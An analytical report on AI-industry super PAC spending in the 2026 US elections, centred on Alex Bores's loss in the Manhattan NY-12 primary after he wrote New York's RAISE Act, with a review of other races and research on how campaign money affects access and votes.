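Bores co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would have required them to adopt a safety protocol before releasing a model, give the protocol to state authorities, review their safety every year and disclose incidents within 72 hours. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

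Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul then proposed scaling it back, Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed the original text in December on the condition that legislators pass her amendments, which became law in March. The amended act cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same threshold as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

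These were substantial concessions. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.02% of annual revenue. The revenue threshold also exempts a well-funded lab that has no sales from the main duties. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. But large developers still have to publish their safety protocols, and New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

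The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so no company had to comply with it yet when Manhattan residents voted.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future opposed the original bill and accepted the amended one, but it kept attacking Bores and calling his views extreme, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. Its objections to him therefore went beyond what the final law required. Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, accused him of wanting to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" instead of seeking national solutions, even though Bores was running for Congress.

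The network had little hope of replacing Bores with an opponent of AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told Brown and colleagues that such a liberal district was an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to invest. Brad Carson of Public First was also comfortable with Lasher and said "We win either way" six days before the vote.

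Attacking Bores makes more sense as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Leading the Future wanted to show politicians that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores was the obvious target because his name was on the best-known state AI law after California's and he was running for an open seat. Lasher had only supported the same law, and the network did not target him.

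### How much each side spent

The figures below are running totals.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nearly $120,000 | – |
| Late January 2026 | About $446,000 | – |
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 from Public First |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, not counting Chris Larsen's group |
| Final | $8.2 million | $13.2 million to $15.0 million from Public First; $18 million to $19 million from all groups |

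The first two rows come from City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), and the February row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the support for early June as $3.0 million from Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, $1.9 million from Larsen's You Can Push Back and almost $600,000 from Dream NYC.

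Public First spent most of its money, at least $10 million, in roughly the last three weeks of the campaign. In the same period, Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent about $4 million more on its attacks on Bores.

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, mainly because they cover different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks and is almost exactly the sum of the $8.2 million spent against Bores and Citation Needed's lower count of Public First's spending. Using Transformer's higher count would raise the total to $23.2 million. It is unclear why the two counts differ by $1.8 million, but committees often amend their early reports, and a tracker can then miss an expenditure or count it twice.

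The larger totals include spending by the other groups that supported Bores. You Can Push Back eventually spent $3.3 million. Adding that to Transformer's $15.0 million gives about $18 million, which was also Politico's tally on election night, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Dream NYC's spending brings the total to about $19 million, the figure Rogelberg used. Adding the $8 million spent against Bores gives $27 million.

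By any of these counts, far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Public First alone outspent Think Big by at least 60 percent, and all the pro-Bores groups together spent more than twice as much as Think Big. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, so his money was not entirely separate from the companies' rivalry.

### The advertisements

An early Think Big ad did argue about policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. This was the network's real objection to Bores, but it probably had limited appeal to Manhattan Democrats, who had no particular reason to want the federal government under President Trump in charge of AI.

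The second ad, in January, was about immigration. Bores had worked for the data company Palantir, a contractor for the immigration agency ICE, and the ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by "powering their deportations". Wright quotes another line in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." The accusation was likely to be especially damaging in this primary because federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher went there that weekend to join the protests.

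Bores's lawyers called the claims false and defamatory in cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations. They also accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on a Friday that stations could not pull the ad over the weekend. Think Big kept running the ad. Vlasto called on Bores to disclose everything he had done at Palantir and what he had earned there.

City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) gives a more complicated history than either side did. Bores joined Palantir in November 2014 and left in March 2019. By the time he left, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He said he never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign said he refused a Justice Department request to add immigration work to a contract he did handle. Nothing in the published record contradicts him, so the ad's claim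 that he powered deportations lacks support.

Bores's own account slightly oversimplified his departure, however. In 2022 he said he had quit when Palantir decided to renew the ICE contract without the safeguards he wanted. The renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left, though his spokesperson said he had expected it. Palantir had worked with ICE since before he joined, and critics had publicly objected for two years before he left. A voter could reasonably dislike this history without believing the ad. A civil rights nonprofit also criticized him over it in January, so the subject would probably have come up even if Think Big had stayed out of the race.

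Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's own donors. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, and not to Think Big. That is correct, but the two committees have the same leaders and most of the same funders, and many viewers would have wanted to know that a founder of Palantir was helping the people who attacked Bores for working there.

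Bores's supporters advertised mainly against the other side's donors. Their ads claimed that "rightwing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat and praised Bores for "standing up to Big Tech", according to a press report quoted on the link blog skybrian. These ads at least told voters that the race involved technology companies, but the supporters were less open about the technology company behind Public First's best-known gift and the cryptocurrency billionaire who was paying for some of the ads.

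In the June debates, Bores's opponents called him a pawn in a corporate battle, and Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Vlasto made the same charge. Bores answered that teachers, technology workers and progressive activists had joined his side, and that the dispute was about whether to regulate the powerful. Carson said that Public First had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

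### How Bores used the attacks

Bores treated Leading the Future as an asset from the start. In November 2025 he thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. In January he called his district "ground zero" for a movement against what he described as AI oligarchs. City & State (2026) reported in February that his spokesperson defended his heavy fundraising outside New York, saying he was raising money from ordinary Americans "wherever he can get it to fight back".

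His supporters spread the same message. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about AI risk, argued that if the industry crushed him, other politicians would conclude that opposing it ends careers. This is an effective way to ask for money, but every such appeal also spread Leading the Future's warning a bit further, because the network wanted politicians to believe more or less the same thing.

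The attacks don't explain all of his fundraising, since he took in $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, in October, before Think Big had run any ads. By 3 June he had raised about $3.7 million, $1 million more than Lasher but less than Schlossberg or Conway. Employees of Anthropic had given him $186,000 by early June, according to Transformer, and employees of OpenAI had given him $57,500 even as the company's president helped pay for the campaign against him.

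### Polls and the result

| Dates | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
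| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | – |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| 23 June | Result | 35% | 39% | 11% | – |

These polls are hard to read as a trend. Two that overlapped in late February put Bores at 20 percent and 11 percent. The 20 percent figure came from Dream NYC, which supported him, according to Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*. Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. In Hart's polls, Bores rose by two points between March and May, and Lasher by six. In GQR's, Bores rose by 15 points and Lasher by 12, but GQR's May figures include no undecided voters, which makes every candidate look stronger.

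Around the end of May, Lasher led 32 percent to 21 percent in an AARP-commissioned Siena survey of 416 likely primary voters aged 50 and over. These voters wanted a representative who would protect the republic and help them with the cost of living, Social Security and health care.

Lasher won by about 4,300 votes out of almost 108,000. Nina Schwalbe, a scientist, took 7 percent and Conway 6 percent. Lasher carried the Upper West Side comfortably and did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores had expected to be strong. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

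### Did the attacks defeat him?

The attack ads could have changed the result. If 2 percent of the people who voted had switched from Lasher to Bores, Bores would have won. Think Big spent about $76 for every vote cast in the primary, and the ICE ads suited the electorate. Older people watch more television, so the attacks may also help explain why Bores did poorly with them.

Bores's allies spent about $175 for every vote cast, most of it at the end of the campaign. Emerson's mid-May poll, taken before more than half of the AI money arrived, had Lasher two points ahead, well within the margin of error. Between that poll and election day, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17. The claim that Think Big's last $4 million changed many votes would need an explanation of why Public First's last $10 million didn't change more.

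The ads supporting Bores may have lost him some votes. Many came from groups with ties to Anthropic, which made the charge that he belonged to a company more believable and let Lasher present himself as the candidate neither side had bought. Negative ads may also work better per dollar than positive ones. Both explanations are reasonable, but there is no direct evidence for either from this race.

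### Did they help him?

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in the single digits before the Leading the Future network began opposing him, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". On the eve of the vote, NPR similarly judged that the ads, mailers and texts had mostly raised his profile in a crowded field.

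The timing only loosely fits Calvin's view that the industry helped Bores. Bores was still at 9 percent in early February, two months after the first attack ad, and seems to have gained most of his early support in the following weeks. Think Big was stepping up its attacks then, but Public First also started advertising for him, and Carolyn Maloney, a former congresswoman from the East Side, endorsed him. The attacks probably led to much of the supportive spending, since Public First exists to counter Leading the Future and Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates. So Calvin may be right, although the help came from $19 million in supportive ads as well as public sympathy.

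Lasher's rise is the main difficulty for this account. He was also in single digits in early February, and nobody in the AI industry was attacking or promoting him. He still climbed from 8 percent to 39 percent and finished ahead of Bores, so a candidate in this race could evidently gain that much support without attacks from a well-known opponent.

Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat, and took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible. This is weak evidence. The winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, so the network had little to celebrate even if its ads had decided the race.

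### Endorsements, geography and Michael Bloomberg

Lasher had advantages that would have mattered in a race without AI money. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and Hochul also backed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that he presented himself as the most experienced candidate, and that his liberal Zionist views matched those of many voters in the most heavily Jewish district in the country. But the leading candidates mostly agreed about Israel, so his views on it can't have set him apart from Bores very much.

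The district has long been divided between its West Side and its East Side. In 2022, Nadler used his West Side base to beat Maloney, who was also an incumbent. Lasher inherited that base. Rogelberg wrote that people had expected Lasher to win.

If Bloomberg's $10 million is counted with the $8.2 million in attacks, outside groups and donors spent nearly equal sums, about $18 million to Bores's disadvantage and $18 million to $19 million to his advantage. With spending that even, the support of the retiring congressman and the governor seems the likeliest explanation for the winner's narrow victory, and it accounts for the result at least as well as any theory about AI. This doesn't show that Bores would have lost without the attacks, because many things could have decided a race with a four-point margin.

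### What one race can show about cause

Whether Bores would have won without the attack ads is a separate question from whether he would have won if the industry had ignored him. He lost to Lasher by four points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the attack ads reduced his margin by five points and the supporting ads increased it by eight. Without the attack ads but with the same support, he would have won by one point. If the industry had ignored him and the funders of the supporting ads had therefore stayed out too, he would have lost by seven.

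On those numbers, Leading the Future's ads defeated Bores, but he still did better than he would have if the group had never targeted him. People who argue about the race often treat one of these claims as refuting the other. The real numbers are unknown, and they can't be worked out from spending reports or vote totals. To estimate them, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar voters who saw different ads, but everyone in the district lived through the same campaign.

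The better-funded side lost, so AI money could not simply buy the seat. Work on an AI safety law also did not make a candidate unelectable, at least among Manhattan Democrats, since Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and a co-sponsor took 74 percent of the vote between them. Voters had many other reasons to choose either man, so that share does not measure support for the act, and a Republican who sponsored the same bill in Texas might fare quite differently.

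It is also unclear how other politicians read the outcome. A state legislator might notice only that the industry attacked Bores and he lost, and miss that more than twice as much money was spent supporting him as opposing him, and that Lasher has replaced him as the industry's local problem. Whether members of Congress became more cautious has to be judged from their record in Washington.

### What they said afterwards

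Bores congratulated Lasher on election night and told his supporters, "While we came up short, we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten." In his victory speech, Lasher addressed the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, telling them "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

Vlasto did not comment on the loss when Axios asked, but said that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Public First attributed a rise in its donations to a backlash against the industry's spending. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to be able to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and had failed. He also found it hard to imagine another contest like this one.

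By the autumn, little enthusiasm remained for repeating the campaign. Sledge suggested that the Manhattan primary had "forced the industry to step away from the limelight", though the same article also cites as a cause public anger about data centers and jobs, which was growing regardless of the primary. Lasher won the seat in November and takes office in January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act comes into force.

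## How the backed candidates fared in other races

Almost every candidate the two networks backed outside Manhattan won a primary. In November their candidates in safe seats won too, but most of those in close races lost. These results are weak evidence of how much AI money influenced the races, because the networks usually chose people who were already ahead and Democrats did well almost everywhere in November.

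### The spring primaries

American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, backed four House candidates in Texas, and all four became their party's nominees. The money probably mattered more to some than to others. Chris Gober got about $747,000, and The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. He was a first-time nominee for an open seat, so the ads may well have helped him. The same may be true of Jessica Steinmann, who got $511,000 in another crowded race for an open seat.

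Tom Sell's victory is much weaker evidence. American Mission stayed out of his race until he had won 40 percent of the first-round vote, more than double any rival's share, and then spent $579,000 on the runoff. Jace Yarbrough, who got almost $130,000, secured the nomination when the runner-up dropped out.

Public First's Texas candidates did equally well. Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz won Republican nominations with about $234,000 and $480,000 in support, respectively. Colin Allred, with nearly $150,000, beat Representative Julie Johnson in a Democratic runoff. Johnson had also called for a federal AI framework on the House floor, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy.

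In North Carolina's 1st district, Laurie Buckhout won a crowded Republican primary after American Mission spent $509,000 supporting her. Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois.

The Illinois claim was only half right. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million attacking Jackson. Public First's side won what was the most direct clash between the networks outside New York.

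It is hard to know how much the attacks on Jackson mattered. His 2013 guilty plea in a fraud scandal already gave voters a good reason to reject him. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, was also spending more than $800,000 against another of Miller's rivals in the same primary.

When the networks backed the same candidate, as with Byron Donalds in Florida, the candidate's success could not show which network's policy voters preferred.

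By early July, 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future had faced primary voters, and all but Jackson had won, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Alex Bores had lost. In April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the industry groups had won nearly all their races.

White, in *Election results*, combined crypto and AI money and found that the super PACs had achieved their primary goals in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the money had gone to the winning side, because the groups spent more on average in the races they lost.

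Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate in June after the White House had pressured him to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he had campaigned openly against AI super PAC money. His victory is some evidence that Republicans can support AI safety and still win in a Republican state, though it is only one state race, and Leading the Future did not spend millions against him as it did against Bores.

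### The November results

The table shows the AI industry money and the outcome in seven competitive races. The figures come mainly from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Margins are based on vote counts from the day after the election.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
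|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D), by 4.4 points |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz, by 5.1 points |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D), by 5.8 points |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Don Davis (D), by 3.3 points |
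| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts, by 6.6 points |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |

Democrats won all six races between a Democrat and a Republican, regardless of which network spent money or which side it supported. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, was running against an independent. Leading the Future backed three Republicans who lost and one Democrat who won. Public First backed two Republicans who lost, and one of its two successes came from opposing a Republican. Both networks would have done badly in these races even if their ads had had no effect.

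The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Published figures for the support Graham received range from White's $4.1 million to $5.2 million in Citation Needed's later count, probably because late reports kept arriving. The total includes money for her primary runoff. Two super PACs, American Mission and the pro-data-center Building the Future, provided the money.

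Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname is the best evidence from November that AI money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help, since the sponsors gave Andrews something to campaign against. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Maine, Iowa and Kansas, where White found that a conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, had spent less than $1 million in each state, so Graham might have lost without the nickname. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) partly attributes Democratic victories to voters' anger over data centers, but that anger is hard to separate from everything else that helped Democrats.

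The summer tallies were premature because Buckhout and Flint, who both won their primaries with Leading the Future's help, lost in November. When Leading the Future announced its support for Flint in the spring, Fox News described his district as reliably Republican and President Trump had endorsed him, so the group may have thought he was sure to win. The safety-minded super PAC Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, more than Leading the Future had spent to get her nominated.

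Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This overstates Public First's success, because Republicans it backed lost in Florida and Alabama. In Florida, it spent more than three times as much on Singer as Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz.

The network's largest known commitment in the autumn was a reported $3.5 million for Scott Wiener in San Francisco. As a state senator, Wiener wrote California's frontier AI safety law, and he is the closest West Coast equivalent to Bores. The sum is more than four times what Public First's super PACs spent on their average candidate other than Bores, so at least in this race, the network was still willing to spend heavily on a candidate with a record of passing AI safety rules.

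#### The overall tallies

In the widest count, from Molly White's tracker, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). The two networks spent about $64 million of that, and groups such as You Can Push Back and Alliance for a Better Future spent the rest.

By White's count, $50.2 million of the money benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. About $27 million of the Democratic share went to the Manhattan primary, where Democrats were running against each other, so the totals don't show that the AI industry preferred Democrats. Excluding that race, Republicans got somewhat more than Democrats.

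Sataua's tally of the closest races for Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either network had lost. WIRED's *The biggest pro-AI super PAC network didn't really impact the midterms* looked only at Leading the Future and reached a similar judgment, because most of the network's general election money had gone to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concluded that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups won every safe race, but that most of the groups' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The finding about competitive races mostly reflects crypto money, because the crypto industry spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

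### Why the money went to safe seats

Sledge combined FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. By 26 October the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Five percent of the total is about $3 million, so roughly $5.5 million of the general election money went to seats where one party had a clear advantage.

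The other 95 percent includes spending on primaries, and Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt, above all the one in Manhattan. White's guide counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it a toss-up or leaning toward one party, and it uses polls to classify primaries. By this standard, only 26 percent of the contests in which crypto and AI groups spent were competitive, but those contests received 72 percent of the dollars. The AI networks spent heavily on close primaries but mostly avoided close general elections.

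The 5 percent figure also leaves out the money for Wiener, which does not appear in the super PACs' totals. Race ratings would not have settled how to classify that money, because they show only which party is likely to win a seat. San Francisco is safely Democratic, but California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so a Democrat there could still lose to another Democrat.

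Sledge's main explanation is fear of a backlash against AI and data centers. The large sum that Leading the Future left unspent supports this explanation. The fear was reasonable, since voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, according to Stan.

Another explanation, from Sledge in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), is that the networks may want to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress". A few members who can stop a bill can be as useful to an industry as members who can pass one. For this purpose, a candidate who is certain to win is a better investment than one with an even chance of losing. Supporting safe candidates is also cheap, because half a million dollars is a memorable favor to a member with no serious opponent but would barely be noticed in a Senate race.

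The wish to make friends explains the choice of safe seats better than the backlash does, because Leading the Future was already supporting likely winners in the spring. For example, Think Big spent $1.1 million on Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, according to Transformer. The backlash seems to better explain why the network kept so much cash, since there were plenty of other safe incumbents it could have befriended.

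Neither explanation is needed for Public First, whose super PACs had little left for the autumn after spending so much on Bores.

Primaries may also have been attractive because a small amount of money can make more difference there. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent more than $4 billion on ads in House and Senate races, much of it on the contests that would decide control of Congress. A network with $10 million can't have much effect on those contests. In Gober's primary, by contrast, less than $1 million paid for nearly half of his advertising. A group that wants allies in both parties also has to be careful about general elections, where helping one party's candidate means trying to defeat the other's.

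Leading the Future may also have become more cautious about attacking candidates. A person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores, according to an article republished by Encode AI, a group that supports stricter rules. If that's right, legislators have less to fear from the network's remaining money than the amount suggests. But the source was anonymous, and the network could easily change its strategy.

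### Why a win rate misleads

Suppose a network backs 18 favorites in safe seats and two candidates in close races. The 18 favorites win, the other two lose, and the network announces a 90 percent success rate. The same 18 would have won if it had spent nothing. Its ads might even have caused one of the two losses, and the success rate would still be 90 percent.

Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake had picked the winner in all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Choosing sides in those 18 by coin flip would yield nine winners on average.

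Leading the Future's record of 25 wins in 26 primaries has the same problem. Some of the 25 winners were sitting members of Congress, and Sell had a commanding lead before the network spent anything on him. Christopher Lee, who used to help House Democrats' campaign committee decide which races to fund, told Fortune (2026) that "the money followed the polling", not the reverse.

#### A fairer comparison

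A fair estimate of the money's effect starts with each candidate's chance of winning before the spending began. In the example above, suppose that each of the 18 favorites had a 95 percent chance and each of the other two candidates had a 50 percent chance. The expected number of wins is 18 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5, or 18.1. The network's candidates won 18 races, so there is no sign that its spending accomplished anything.

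Citation Needed's *Elections* allows a rough comparison with similar candidates who had no AI super PAC spending in their races. It lists 20 such candidates who received contributions from AI companies or their executives. Eleven of them were on the November ballot as likely or solid favorites by Cook's ratings, and all eleven won. A super PAC network should therefore expect all its candidates in safe seats to win even if its ads have no effect.

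There are too few close races to show whether the spending worked. If a network's spending raised a candidate's chance of winning a toss-up race from 50 to 60 percent, a large effect for campaign spending, the network would win six of ten such races on average instead of five. But a network whose ads had no effect would still win six or more of the ten about 38 percent of the time. A researcher would need nearly 200 toss-up races to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the table above has only seven races of any kind.

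The seven also weren't independent, because the same national swing to the Democrats affected nearly all of them. The networks' poor results in November therefore don't show that AI money backfires, any more than their excellent results in the spring showed that it works.

Cook's ratings can't fully solve the problem either. The ones in White's tracker date from late October, when the networks had spent most of their money, so the ratings may already reflect any effect of that spending. Primaries often have no good public polls. One could compare open-seat primaries in which American Mission spent with similar ones in which it didn't, but the network presumably chose its candidates partly for qualities that would have helped them anyway, such as Flint's endorsement from Trump.

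The data limit the more dramatic claims about AI money. Graham, Jackson and Bores all lost, although each had more than $1 million of it spent in their support. The money may have decided the outcome for a few little-known candidates in open primaries, with Gober the most plausible case. The results do not rule out an effect of a few points in such races, which would be valuable to a network.

### Winners who could affect AI bills

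Even if the money did get a candidate elected, a new member may not be able to do much. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the policy consequences would depend on which party had the majority and "what committees these members end up on". New members will not get committee seats until the next Congress organizes in January.

Democrats will take control of both chambers, as Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) noted. This matters far more than any race the networks may have influenced, because the majority party chairs the committees. In the Senate, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell, who wants independent testing of models, is in line to chair. The AI networks did little to bring about the change of majority, since most of their money in the closest November races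 went to Republicans who lost.

The networks' successful candidates mostly have influence on committees other than those that handle AI bills. Ricketts, whom Public First supported, sits on the Senate Banking Committee and will be in the minority. Torres, whom Leading the Future supported, has served on the House Financial Services Committee. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Either man could still vote on an AI bill or offer amendments on the floor, but he would not normally help write it in committee.

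Celeste Maloy of Utah is more closely connected to AI safety legislation than most of the candidates the networks helped. She won her primary with Public First's support and is one of the three House members behind November's bipartisan outline. She was working on AI before the network spent anything, so its money rewarded an interest she already had, though it could also have encouraged her to continue.

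La Shawn Ford of Illinois will also arrive with a record on the issue, having supported bills to regulate AI and cryptocurrency as a state legislator. He won his primary even though Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him. He might be harder to frighten than most new members, but he will have little seniority.

The people with the most power over the next AI bill generally got smaller, direct contributions. AI companies and their executives gave $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who is in line to become Speaker and would then largely decide which bills reach the floor. They gave $96,000 to his deputy, Katherine Clark, and smaller sums to Senators Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper, who both served on the Commerce Committee in the outgoing Congress. All four won seats that Cook had rated solidly Democratic. The donors work for companies that disagree about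 regulation, so the gifts don't show what any of them hoped to get. They do suggest that the expensive races were not the obvious choice for donors who wanted a hearing on a particular bill.

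## What experiments, surveys and the crypto precedent show

Researchers can't use race results to separate the effect of the money from the networks' reasons for spending it, and studies of Congress have the same problem. If legislators who receive AI money meet AI lobbyists more often, the money may have secured the meetings, or the donors may have picked legislators who already agreed with them. An experiment avoids this problem by making the choice at random.

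### Access to congressional offices

In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices belonged to members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill, and everyone hoping to attend had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had the group describe the attendees as "local campaign donors" to about a third of the offices, picked at random, and as "local constituents" in otherwise identical requests to the rest.

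| Who agreed to meet the group | Constituents | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom they met. Eight of 64 offices offered the donors a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with three of 127 for the constituents. If the label had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

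The email did not say how much the donors had given, or that they had given to that member. A network that has just spent $500,000 to help someone win a primary could presumably expect a warmer reception than those donors. But AI companies' lobbyists already get meetings, so the extra access may be worth less to them than to a dozen people the member's office doesn't know.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether access changes laws. Only nine members cosponsored the chemical bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. A later experiment by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence that donors got better treatment when they asked cities for public records. This only weakly challenges the earlier result, because officials must by law answer records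 requests but don't have to meet anyone.

Kalla and Broockman also explain that studies of past donations may miss much of money's influence, because a legislator may want to attract a future donation or prevent one to an opponent. They compare researchers who overlook this to police who decide that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. By the same reasoning, Leading the Future's unspent $20 million may also influence legislators.

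### How many votes an ad campaign can change

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail or canvassers to some voters and not to others, and researchers compare the two groups. On average, contact had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections, in either the earlier experiments or the new ones.

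Contact months before an election did sometimes change minds, but Mother Jones notes that the effect had worn off by election day. Campaigns could also do better by running early experiments to find persuadable voters and then focusing on them. In one state, the labor group Working America gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations this way, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017).

Few of these experiments tested television. To estimate its effect, political scientists have compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters see different numbers of ads. In elections from 2000 to 2018, a candidate who aired 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months gained about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential race, 0.04 to 0.06 points in a Senate race and 0.08 to 0.09 points in a House race. Most field experiments would miss effects this small, so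 the two kinds of research conflict less than they seem to.

Ads probably have more effect in House races because voters know less about the candidates. In large national surveys, nearly half of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were. Primaries offer even more room for persuasion because voters can't choose by party.

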